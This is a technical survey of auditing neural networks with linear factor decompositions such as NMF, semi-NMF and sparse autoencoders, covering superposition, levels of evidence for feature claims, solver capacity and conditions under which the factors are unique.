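# Auditing nonlinear learned models with linear factor decompositions: what the method can show and where it fails

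## What a linear factor decomposition is, and what an audit asks of it

A linear factor decomposition rewrites a large table of numbers as weighted sums of fixed patterns. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the best-known example. Researchers also apply these decompositions to the internal activity of neural networks, hoping the patterns will reveal how a network has divided up its inputs. Jeffrey Elman did this in 1991, when he ran PCA on the hidden states of a simple recurrent network to follow how it processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

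A network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, one per unit, and that list is the layer's activation for the input. (A language model works on text in short pieces called tokens, and every token has its own activation at every layer.) To decompose a layer, an auditor collects the activations for *n* inputs and sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix *X*. If the layer has *d* units, *X* has *d* rows and *n* columns. The decomposition is a pair of matrices whose product comes close to *X*:

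$$X \approx WH, \qquad x_j \approx h_{1j}w_1 + h_{2j}w_2 + \dots + h_{kj}w_k .$$

The *k* columns of *W* are the factors, also called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. Column *j* of *H* holds the coefficients for input *j*, which specify how much of each factor goes into that input's activation. The factors stay the same for all inputs, and only the coefficients change.

Take a layer of three units, three inputs and two factors:

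$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&1\\4&3&3.2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first activation is twice the first factor, and the second activation is three times the second factor. The decomposition approximates the third activation as the sum of the two factors, (1, 1, 3), but the true activation is (1, 1, 3.2), which leaves a residual of 0.2 in the last coordinate. The explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that *WH* reproduces, is above 99 per cent.

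Many pairs of matrices can have the same product, so the formula alone does not determine *W* and *H*. The methods differ in the constraints they put on these two matrices.

### Four methods and their constraints

Sparse coding is the oldest of the four methods that matter here. Most coefficients must be zero or close to it, so that a few factors account for any one input, and the dictionary may hold more factors than the data have dimensions. In 2002 Hoyer, in *Non-negative Sparse Coding*, gave the objective in a form that, with the usual choice of penalty, reads

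$$\min_{W,H}\ \tfrac12\|X-WH\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|h_{ij}| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the size of each coefficient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling every factor and halving every coefficient leaves the product *WH* unchanged but halves the penalty, so any working version has to fix the scale of the factors or of the coefficients. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to natural images and obtained patterns that closely resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

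Factors in sparse coding can cancel one another, because their signs are free. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung argued in 1999 that this goes against the ordinary idea of parts, which make up a whole by addition. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules subtraction out. For a matrix *X* without negative entries, it solves

$$\min_{W,H}\ \|X-WH\|^2 \quad\text{subject to } W\ge 0,\ H\ge 0 .$$

On photographs of faces, NMF produced factors that looked like lips, noses and eyes, while PCA produced patterns spread over the whole face. Much of NMF's appeal comes from this "parts" result, which depends a good deal on the data. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, reproduced it on the original face database, but the same method gave factors covering whole faces on a second database, whose photographs were less well aligned. On filtered natural images, NMF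 produced round blobs instead of the expected oriented edges.

Hoyer's earlier paper had already proposed a remedy, non-negative sparse coding, which keeps the sign constraints of NMF and adds the sparsity penalty. He tested it on 3 × 3 pixel images he had built from ten known patterns, six single bars and four double bars. With ten factors, non-negative sparse coding recovered all ten patterns. Plain NMF failed with any number of factors. Each double bar is just two single bars, so the six single bars can reproduce every image exactly, and the NMF objective doesn't reward finding the double bars as well. A decomposition can therefore have zero error without recovering the patterns used to build the data.

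Pixels are never negative, but activations often are. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, kept the sign constraint on the coefficients and dropped it for the factors and the data. The result is semi-NMF:

$$\min_{W,H}\ \|X-WH\|^2 \quad\text{subject to } H\ge 0 .$$

They arrived at semi-NMF from clustering. K-means, which assigns each data point to the nearest of *k* centres, is a factorisation in which *W* holds the centres and each column of *H* has a single 1 to mark the cluster and zeros elsewhere. If the entries of *H* can take any non-negative value, K-means becomes semi-NMF, and a data point can belong to several clusters by degrees. In a small worked example, a 5 × 7 matrix of mixed signs with two factors, semi-NMF left a residual of 0.27944. The singular value decomposition, which underlies PCA and has no sign constraints, fit the matrix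 practically as well, with a residual of 0.27940, but produced quite different factors.

Researchers have since applied semi-NMF to neural networks. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses it because the activations have negative entries, which ordinary NMF does not allow, and adds a sparsity penalty on the coefficients. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to the MLP layers of a language model (the blocks of ordinary neurons inside it), with one column of the matrix per input.

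The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is sparse coding with a shortcut. Conventional methods solve a fresh optimisation problem to find the coefficients of each input, which, as Barez and colleagues note, does not scale to modern language models. An SAE has an encoder, a small trained network that predicts the coefficients in one step. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version, in which *x* is one activation and *h* its coefficients:

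$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x+b),\qquad \hat x = Wh,\qquad \text{loss}=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\alpha\|h\|_1 .$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the coefficients, which the SAE literature calls latents, cannot be negative, while the factors can have either sign. Semi-NMF has the same sign pattern, but the SAE adds the penalty, the encoder and usually a much larger dictionary. Barez and colleagues list dictionary sizes between 2 and 16 times the dimension of the layer. Several later variants replace the penalty with a hard rule, such as keeping only the *k* largest latents for each input. Cunningham and colleagues also fix every factor at length one, which closes the loophole that Hoyer described.

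### Features as directions, and more features than dimensions

None of these four methods is specific to neural networks. *Position* (2025), a paper on the proper uses of SAEs, notes that early SAEs were trained directly on images, such as handwritten digits, and picked out edges. Treating a layer's factors as belonging to the model therefore requires an assumption about how models store information.

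The usual one is the linear representation hypothesis. A feature, in the sense used here, is a variable that the model itself represents, such as whether a text is in French. The hypothesis is that each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and that the length along this direction gives the feature's strength. In symbols, the activation for an input *x* is approximately

$$a(x)\approx \rho_1(x)\,v_1+\rho_2(x)\,v_2+\dots$$

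where ρ₁(*x*) is the strength of the first feature and *v*₁ its direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. This is why a linear decomposition of a nonlinear model is a reasonable thing to attempt.

The idea that models store features as directions has both empirical and theoretical support. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The theoretical support comes from the architecture. A typical layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron can detect a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction, but would need more layers if it did not. This makes linear storage likely, but *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that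 some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

The second assumption concerns how many features a model stores. A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that stores more than *d* features has to let their directions overlap. This is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. If each feature is rare, two of them seldom occur together, and interference causes little error. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

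*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a still smaller example that can be worked out by hand. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and each present with probability *p*, share a single number *a* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A decoder that reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second makes mistakes only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. For *p* = 0.05, this decoder recovers about 95 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers 50 per cent, however rare the features are. Whether an activation is said to contain a feature therefore depends partly on the kind of decoder allowed.

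Superposition would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). If activations are sparse sums of more directions than there are dimensions, finding those directions is a sparse coding problem. Elhage and colleagues describe the problem as fairly standard apart from its size, which for a very large language model means a matrix of millions of rows by billions of columns. Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to it a year later. The argument for superposition is good, but its main evidence comes from toy networks whose features the experimenters chose, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

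### What an audit must establish

An auditor wants to make claims about a particular model, such as that a credit model relies on the applicant's postcode or that a language model has no feature for deceiving its users. Elhage and colleagues saw the second kind of claim as especially valuable. A complete list of a model's features would help show that certain mechanisms do not exist in it, but they also recognized that nobody knows in advance how many features the list should contain.

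Such claims mix up three questions that an audit must separate: how the data can be decomposed, what the model represents, and what the model uses. NMF finds noses in raw photographs with no network involved. If a nose factor also appears in the activations of a face classifier, the network may have computed noses, or the layer may just be passing on variation that was already in the pixels. A model can also carry information that it never uses. Suppose that, in the numerical example above, the next layer takes input from only the first of the three units. The factorisation would fit the activations as well as before, but the second factor's coefficient would not affect the output, because that factor has a zero in the first position.

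Shi and colleagues divide claims about a feature into six levels, according to the evidence each claim needs. Their definitions follow in plain words, each with the feature "this text is in French" as an example.

- L1, represented: some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a baseline that does not see them. A classifier that reads the layer names the language more often than one that always guesses the commonest language.
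- L2, accessible: a decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy. A single weighted sum of the layer's units recovers 95 per cent of the variance in whether a text is French.
- L3, identified: the activations alone are enough to recover the feature's direction, apart from order, sign and scale. An auditor who has never labelled a French text fits a dictionary, and one of its factors lies along the direction that the model uses for French.
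- L4, substitutable: the rest of the model behaves as before when the reconstruction takes the place of the true activations. The model still continues a French passage with the same words.
- L5, causally used: changing the feature inside the running model changes the output through the claimed pathway. With the French factor removed, the model drifts into English, and it does so by way of the later units that the auditor had named.
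- L6, mechanism explained: the account of the feature correctly predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it. The auditor says beforehand which later factors will fall to zero, and which words will follow, if someone switches the French factor on in the middle of an English sentence.

Meeting a higher level does not necessarily mean meeting the ones below it. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature's value can be readable while the dictionary behind it remains undetermined (L2 without L3), and that a reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing its original computation (L4 without L6). A close fit of *WH* to *X* is not one of the levels. Neither is a convincing verbal label for a factor, since a feature that is easy to describe may still have no effect on the output.

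In one case study, Cunningham and colleagues found a factor that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the activations of the running model, the token whose score fell most was "s", the usual continuation after an apostrophe in English. This causal test is evidence at L5 for that one factor. It leaves L3 open, because another dictionary might decompose the same activations differently and contain a factor that passes the same test. Their own dictionary has at least two more apostrophe factors, one for contractions like "they'll" and one for contractions like "don't", and the test does not show whether the model draws these distinctions or the dictionary introduced them.

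## Choosing what to factorise, the constraints and the solver

NMF, semi-NMF and SAEs can decompose almost any table of numbers, so an auditor must first choose which table to build. The table can hold the raw inputs, a layer's activations, or a measure of how strongly each weight affects each prediction. Raw inputs don't depend on the model, so their factors describe the data rather than the model.

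### Raw inputs: the audio interpreters

The interpreters that Parekh and colleagues built for audio classifiers, starting with *Listen to Interpret* (2022), explain a trained classifier's decisions through sounds that a user can play. First, without using the classifier, NMF splits a collection of sounds into spectral patterns, which are the factors, and the times at which each pattern is active, which are the coefficients. The patterns form a dictionary that stays fixed while a second network, the interpreter, learns to map the classifier's hidden layers to coefficients for it. For a given recording, the user gets a version that emphasises the parts most relevant to the decision. Parekh and colleagues showed this working on several classification tasks, including music and street recordings with more than one label per clip.

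If the classifier is replaced with another one, even an untrained one, the dictionary stays the same and only the map from the hidden layers changes. If this map reproduces the coefficients of a pattern that sounds like a dog barking, the hidden layers carry information about when dogs bark, which is a claim at level L1 or L2 on the scale of Shi and colleagues. Whether the classifier treats barking as a unit remains open, because the bark was in the dictionary from the start. This is not a problem for a tool that produces listenable explanations, but an auditor who wants to know how a network has divided up its inputs needs a dictionary that depends on the network.

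### Rectified activations in image networks

Activations depend on the network. In image classifiers they also suit NMF, because many of these networks apply ReLU after each layer and so have no negative activations. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk knew of no earlier attempt to run NMF on a trained network's activations when they wrote *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018).

A layer of such a network divides the image into a grid and holds a list of numbers, often 256 or 512 of them, for each cell. Deep Feature Factorization (DFF) treats every cell as a separate column of *X*, so ten images with 14 × 14 cells each give 1,960 columns. NMF then finds *k* factors. To show where a factor is strong, DFF puts its coefficients back in their places on the grid and enlarges the result to the size of the image, which gives a heat map. The factorisation doesn't use the position of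 a cell or the image it came from, so shuffling the columns would leave the factors unchanged. If a heat map covers the same body part in image after image, that consistency must come from the activations, because nothing in NMF favours connected regions.

Collins and colleagues ran DFF on photographs of a gymnast, using the deepest convolutional layer of the classifier VGG-19. With *k* = 1, the factor covered most of her body. With *k* = 2, her midsection separated from her limbs, with *k* = 3 her arms separated from her legs, and with *k* = 4 a factor for the beam appeared. DFF worked on sets of as few as five images, and it also found coherent parts in pictures of the Taj Mahal, which is not one of the classes the network had learned.

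Collins and colleagues also measured how well a single factor locates the object that a set of photographs has in common. Their poster reports that on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark it did so in 42.87 per cent of images on average, against 41.97 per cent for the best earlier method in their comparison. Results varied widely by object, from 79 per cent for cats to 4 per cent for chairs. These scores compare heat maps with outlines that people drew, so a high score means that the network's activations group parts of an image roughly as people would. It does not show whether the classifier relies on that grouping, because DFF does not use the classifier's output.

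Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, brought the output in. Their procedure explains one class at a time, such as "chain saw":

1. Collect the images that the model assigns to the class, whether or not it is right.
2. Cut them into crops, enlarge each crop to the normal input size, and record its activation at a late layer, averaged over the grid. Each crop gives one column.
3. Run NMF on these columns.
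4. For a new image, keep the dictionary fixed and find the non-negative coefficients that fit its activation best.
5. Vary the coefficients and measure each factor's total Sobol index, which is the share of the output's variance that involves this factor, alone or in combination with others.

Step 1 matters because an auditor who selects images by their correct label, or keeps only those the model classifies correctly, leaves the model's mistakes out of the matrix. In one example, a standard classifier labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential factors represented dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people tend to wear when they clear snow.

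For "chain saw", the factors appeared to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict the classifier's output on images they have not seen. CRAFT significantly improved these predictions in two of three scenarios. Because step 5 measures an effect on the output, CRAFT comes closer than DFF to supporting a claim at L5, but only for the factors that NMF found.

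The auditor also chooses which layer to factorise. Towards the end of a classifier, activations within a class become similar, and distinct concepts merge into a single factor. When a factor makes no sense, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops where that factor is strongest and runs NMF on their activations at an earlier layer, where the factor may split into more coherent parts. The DFF poster also reports that the match between factors and body parts changes with depth. An auditor who has looked at only one layer therefore can't conclude that the network fails to separate two concepts.

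### Language models: semi-NMF on neurons

Language models offer two main places to collect activations. One is the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output, where most SAE work takes place. The other is inside an MLP block. Each neuron *i* there has a fixed output vector *v*ᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation *a*ᵢ:

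$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=a_1v_1+a_2v_2+\dots$$

Both places contain negative numbers. Ecco, a software library for inspecting language models, sets them to zero before running NMF. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to the neurons in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. Each factor is then a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together, and applying the same weights to the neurons' output vectors gives the direction the group adds to the residual stream. The researchers chose neurons, they argue, because each factor then consists of identifiable parts of the model, whereas an SAE on the residual stream learns its directions from scratch.

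The procedure starts from random matrices and alternates between solving for the best factors and adjusting the coefficients while keeping them non-negative. It then keeps only the largest few per cent of the entries in each factor and sets the rest to zero. This step limits how many neurons make up a factor, whereas an SAE's sparsity limits how many factors are active on an input. The coefficient matrix also records which tokens contributed to each factor, so the auditor can read off the factor's strongest examples.

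Shafran and colleagues compared the semi-NMF factors with two kinds of SAE: public ones trained on MLP outputs, and small ones they trained on the same data with the same number of factors. In the first test, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) described each factor from its strongest examples, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than 75 per cent of the semi-NMF factors responded more strongly to the fitting sentences, which was about the same as for the public SAEs and better than for the small ones.

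The second test was causal. They prompted the model with "I think that", amplified one factor during generation, and had GPT-4o-mini score the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the factor's description. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE at every layer they tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

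The result makes semi-NMF a serious alternative to SAEs at this scale, with some reservations. The small SAEs were hard to train, and Shafran and colleagues expect that more tuning would make them more competitive. They did not test 500 factors or more, or compare different starting points. The same language model wrote the descriptions and graded the texts. Each factor's score is its best result over seven strengths and two signs, so it measures what the factor can do at a well-chosen setting. The steering test also shows only that the later layers respond to a direction when someone pushes along it, not that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use.

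A smaller experiment on GPT-2 Large examined how the factors are built. The factors for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each has some neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Sunday raised "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. The other days followed the same pattern, except that Thursday's neurons also slightly raised "Wednesday" and Saturday's slightly raised "Sunday".

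### Gradient information

Activations record the state of a model at one layer. Matena and Raffel, in *NPEFF*, factorise something closer to the computation itself, namely how sensitive each prediction is to each of the model's weights. For an input *x* and weights θ, they compute

$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y|x)}\big[(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x))^2\big].$$

The gradient gives the change in the log-probability of label *y* per small change in each weight. Squaring it and averaging over the labels produces one non-negative number per weight, the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. These numbers form a matrix with one column per example, which NMF can factorise directly. A factor is a set of weights that matter together, and a coefficient indicates how much an example depends on that set. The method assumes that a network has a stock of sub-computations, each with its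 own weights, and uses a few of them on any one input.

Real models have too many weights for this to be practical without shortcuts. Matena and Raffel kept only the largest entries for each example, and scaled every example to the same length because unusual examples otherwise dominated the factors. They applied the method to an image classifier, using 512 factors and 20,000 images, and applied a variant that also tracks interactions between weights to two BERT language models. They then fitted coefficients to new examples and looked at the examples with the highest coefficients for each factor. One factor of the image classifier picked out yellow vehicles, with school buses at the top, and another picked out striped animals, including fish and molluscs. A factor in a model that detects duplicate questions responded to pairs that differ only in the place they ask about, such as the best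 eye hospital in Kolkata and in Pune.

The main advantage for an audit is that the factors can be tested by perturbing the weights. A small change δ to the weights changes the prediction by a KL divergence of approximately ½δᵀ*F*(*x*)δ, where *F*(*x*) is the full Fisher matrix. A change designed to disturb one factor should therefore mainly alter the predictions on examples with a high coefficient for that factor. Matena and Raffel report that their experiments supported this. However, the method requires a gradient for every label with non-negligible probability, and the factors can be interpreted only through their top examples.

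### Rank, dictionary width and sparsity

In all these procedures the auditor has to set the number of factors in advance. Too few factors merge things that the model may keep apart, as with the gymnast's arms and legs, while too many split things that may belong together. Larger SAEs, for example, often have several factors where a smaller SAE has one. Shafran and colleagues deliberately merged factors by applying semi-NMF to the factors themselves, with a smaller *k* each time. The factors for single days merged into groups such as the weekend, and then into "day of the week". Both the narrow and the broad factors may be real, in which case the number of factors determines which of them the auditor reports.

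Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many factors to use. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) tried every rank from 2 to 10 on measurements of facial movement, and the error fell steadily, with no sharp bend to mark a stopping point. The paper settled on three factors because adding more brought diminishing returns, three agreed with earlier work, and three are easy to visualise and interpret. Ease of interpretation is a fair reason in exploratory work, but in an audit it makes the finding depend partly on what is convenient for the reader.

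Adding a component to PCA leaves the earlier ones unchanged, but raising the rank in NMF can change all the factors, as *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) points out. An auditor who reports a factor found at rank 10 should therefore check that a similar factor appears at ranks 9 and 11. That study chose among ranks 2 to 7 by leaving out one year of events at a time, then measuring the error on the missing year and how much the factors changed. The same procedure works for activations if the auditor leaves out whole groups of inputs, such as one topic or one source of text.

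For a network, the rank can also be chosen by its effect on the predictions. *FACE* (2025), which adds to NMF a penalty for changing the classifier's predictions, tested ranks from 5 to 50 on a ResNet-34 image classifier. It scored each rank by how the prediction changed as factors were added or removed in order of importance. On two of the three datasets, the scores rose sharply up to 25 factors and then levelled off. Such a plateau is better evidence than an error curve because it depends on the parts of the activation that affect the output. It still doesn't identify a single best rank, since all the ranks on the plateau score about equally well.

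In sparse coding and SAEs the penalty λ also has to be set. Its effect is easiest to see with a single factor *w* of length one and a non-negative coefficient. Minimising ½‖*x* − *hw*‖² + λ*h* gives

$$h=\max(w^{\top}x-\lambda,\ 0).$$

With a penalty of λ = 0.5, a coefficient that should be 2 comes out as 1.5, and one that should be 0.3 becomes zero. A large penalty therefore removes weak factors and understates strong ones. Enforcing more sparsity can also leave factors that are never active on any input, as Shafran and colleagues found with their small SAEs on Gemma. With no penalty, and more factors than dimensions, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce the same activation exactly. The threshold λ is in the units of the activations, so the same value removes more factors in a layer where activations are small. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies an SAE to the language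 model Claude 3 Sonnet, first rescales the activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions.

### One pass or an optimisation for every input

Given a dictionary, the auditor still has to compute the coefficients. For a few dozen NMF factors, this is a small least-squares problem, which CRAFT solves for each image. With thousands of overlapping factors, the auditor can use an SAE's one-pass encoder or run an iterative solver on each input. FISTA, a common solver, starts with all coefficients at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the residual and shrinks them towards zero until they settle.

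A small example shows what the iterations are for. Take three factors in two dimensions, *w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (0, 1) and *w*₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be exactly *w*₃. Its inner products with the factors are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three seem to be present. A solver that minimises the sum of the coefficients uses *w*₃ alone, with a sum of 1, and sets the other two coefficients to zero, because the alternative 0.6*w*₁ + 0.8*w*₂ has a sum of 1.4. An encoder that applies a threshold of 0.9 to the inner products would also get this case right, but it would miss *w*₁ when the activation is 0.5*w*₁.

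Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much room a layer needs for each kind of readout. Suppose a layer of *d* neurons stores *m* features along directions *a*ⱼ, with at most *k* of them active at once and values *z*ⱼ between −1 and 1. A linear readout estimates feature *i* with a fixed vector *b*ᵢ, which gives

$$\hat z_i=z_i\,b_i^{\top}a_i+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,b_i^{\top}a_j .$$

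The sum is interference. In the worst case all its terms have the same sign, so to keep the total error below ε each overlap must be smaller than about ε/*k*. Fitting *m* directions with overlaps this small takes a number of dimensions proportional to (*k*/ε)² log *m*. Garg and colleagues proved that no cleverer choice of directions does much better:

$$d\ \gtrsim\ \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\ \text{ (linear readout)},\qquad d\ \approx\ k\log\frac{m}{k}\ \text{ (sparse optimisation)}.$$

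The required width grows almost quadratically with the number of active features for a linear readout, but only linearly, up to a logarithmic factor, for sparse optimisation. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout, as an ordinary SAE encoder does, hardly changes the near-quadratic bound.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that representing a million features with 100 active at once takes about 20,000 dimensions for a linear readout and about 920 for sparse optimisation. A typical language-model layer has 4,096 dimensions, which would be ample for sparse optimisation but far too few for a linear readout. The estimates assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal one, so they are a better guide to the size of the gap than to the actual widths.

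The quadratic bound also applies to readouts that must succeed on every possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, required only that the readout succeed with high probability when the feature directions are random and the active set is fixed independently of them. A width proportional to *k* log *m* is then enough even for a linear readout, but the constants still matter. With the same million features and 100 active ones, an error of up to 0.5, no noise and a 5 per cent chance of failure, Vompa's formula guarantees success only from about 14,000 dimensions. The bound is cautious, so smaller layers may be enough.

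One-pass encoders may do well on typical inputs and fail on unusual combinations. Related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, and their overlap helps the readout when they occur together. In "Christmas in July", the "December" feature is absent, so the readout loses that help. These are often the inputs that matter to an auditor, because a model's behaviour on rare combinations is the hardest to check by ordinary testing.

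Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known features, withholding certain combinations of features during training. In the simplest version, the first feature occurs with the second, and the second with the third, but the first never occurs with the third. They then used the recovered coefficients to predict whether the first feature was strong, testing only on the withheld combinations. Predictions from FISTA with the true dictionary were about 97 per cent accurate at every size up to 10,000 features. SAEs had no consistent advantage over a linear classifier on the raw activations, and more training data did not close the gap between SAEs and sparse coding.

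A further experiment suggests that the main problem is the SAE's dictionary rather than its encoder. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, recovery barely improved. The dictionary's factors pointed in substantially wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the coefficients and updating the factors, did better up to about 500 features, with 92 per cent accuracy against 83 per cent for the linear classifier. At 5,000 features it also failed, and its factors bore little resemblance to the true ones.

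The differences are small on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the coefficients for eight text datasets. Classical dictionary learning with 16,384 factors averaged 95.79 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 94.63 per cent for an SAE and 95.62 per cent for the raw activations. The figures for the much smaller Pythia-70M were 92.38, 92.21 and 92.21 per cent, respectively. The results show that a per-input solver is practical with dictionaries of that size. They don't show how well it handles new combinations of features, because no public benchmark of natural text withholds them.

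Some SAEs have iterative encoders. Vompa proposes one that repeatedly corrects its first estimate using the residual. Ordinary SAEs may miss some features altogether, because transformers can in principle decode iteratively across their layers, so a language model could store features more densely than a one-pass encoder can read. An SAE's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Running a per-input solver on the SAE's dictionary will reveal some of the encoder's errors, but it can't correct factors that point in the wrong direction.

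## Checking whether the factors are unique

Barin-Pacela and colleagues built their data, so they knew the correct factor directions and could tell that their SAEs had learned wrong ones. An auditor of a real network has only the activations, and several dictionaries may fit them equally well. The auditor then cannot use fit to decide which dictionary reflects the model's own way of dividing up its inputs. A claim at level L3 therefore needs identifiability, meaning that only one set of factors fits the data, apart from reordering and rescaling.

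Without constraints, no factorisation has this property. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, give the standard argument. For any invertible *k* × *k* matrix *Q*,

$$WH=(WQ)(Q^{-1}H),$$

so *WQ* is another dictionary with exactly the same error. Constraints such as non-negativity help by excluding most choices of *Q*.

### Two readings of one table

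Take a layer of two units and record its activations for two inputs, (2, 1) and (1, 2). The resulting matrix has two simple non-negative factorisations:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{H}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}}_{H}.$$

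In the first decomposition, the factors are the mixed patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each input contains exactly one of them. An auditor using it would report that the layer sorts inputs into two kinds. In the second, the factors are the pure parts (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each input contains both, so the auditor would report that the layer records two properties that every input has to some degree. Both decompositions fit perfectly, as do infinitely many dictionaries in between, such as the one with factors (3, 1) and (1, 3).

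Adding two more inputs, with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), leaves the pure parts as the only two-factor solution. The second unit is zero in (3, 0), and non-negative terms can't cancel, so any factor present in that input must also be zero in the second unit. That makes it a multiple of (1, 0). By the same reasoning, (0, 3) requires a multiple of (0, 1), which accounts for both factors. The mixed patterns, (2, 1) and (1, 2), would need a negative coefficient, because (3, 0) is twice (2, 1) minus (1, 2).

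The argument requires both matrices to be non-negative, but semi-NMF constrains only the coefficients. The factors (3, −1) and (−1, 3) reproduce all four inputs with non-negative coefficients. For example, the coefficients for (3, 0) are 9/8 and 3/8. The four inputs therefore make the factors unique under NMF but not under semi-NMF.

### When NMF has only one answer

The two added inputs each contain a single factor. If every factor has such a pure input, the coefficient matrix is separable. David Donoho and Victoria Stodden based a uniqueness result on this condition in 2003, and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues later used it to design algorithms that provably find the factors. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017) point out in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the early uniqueness proofs also required a pattern of zeros in the other matrix. In the example, the zeros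 in (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet this requirement.

A weaker condition, "sufficiently scattered", does without pure inputs. Each input's *k* coefficients are a point in *k*-dimensional space, and all non-negative combinations of these points form a cone. Under separability, this cone fills the whole region where no coordinate is negative. The weaker condition only requires it to contain the round cone

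$$\mathcal C=\{h:\ h_1+\dots+h_k\ \ge\ \sqrt{k-1}\,\|h\|\},$$

which touches every face of that region from the inside. (A further technical requirement restricts how the two cones may touch.)

With three factors, a flat slice through the region is a triangle, and the round cone appears as the circle inscribed in it. Separability requires an input at each corner of the triangle, while scattering only requires the inputs to enclose the circle. Suppose every input mixes two of the three factors in the proportion 3 to 1, and all six such mixtures occur. The inputs then outline a triangle with its corners cut off. The cuts miss the circle, so scattering holds even though no input contains only one factor. If every mixture were half and half, the inputs would outline a smaller triangle inside the circle, and scattering would fail.

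NMF has a unique exact solution if both *W* and *H* are sufficiently scattered, a result that *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) also relies on. Fu and colleagues showed how to drop the condition on *W*. They rescale each factor so that its coefficients sum to one over all inputs, then choose the exact factorisation with the smallest determinant of *W*ᵀ*W*, which measures the volume that the factors span. Only the coefficients have to be non-negative and scattered. In the four-input example, the pure parts span an area of 36 after rescaling, and the factors (3, −1) and (−1, 3) span 72, so this rule selects the pure parts. The rule would suit activations of mixed sign, but the ordinary semi-NMF objective has no term that penalises volume.

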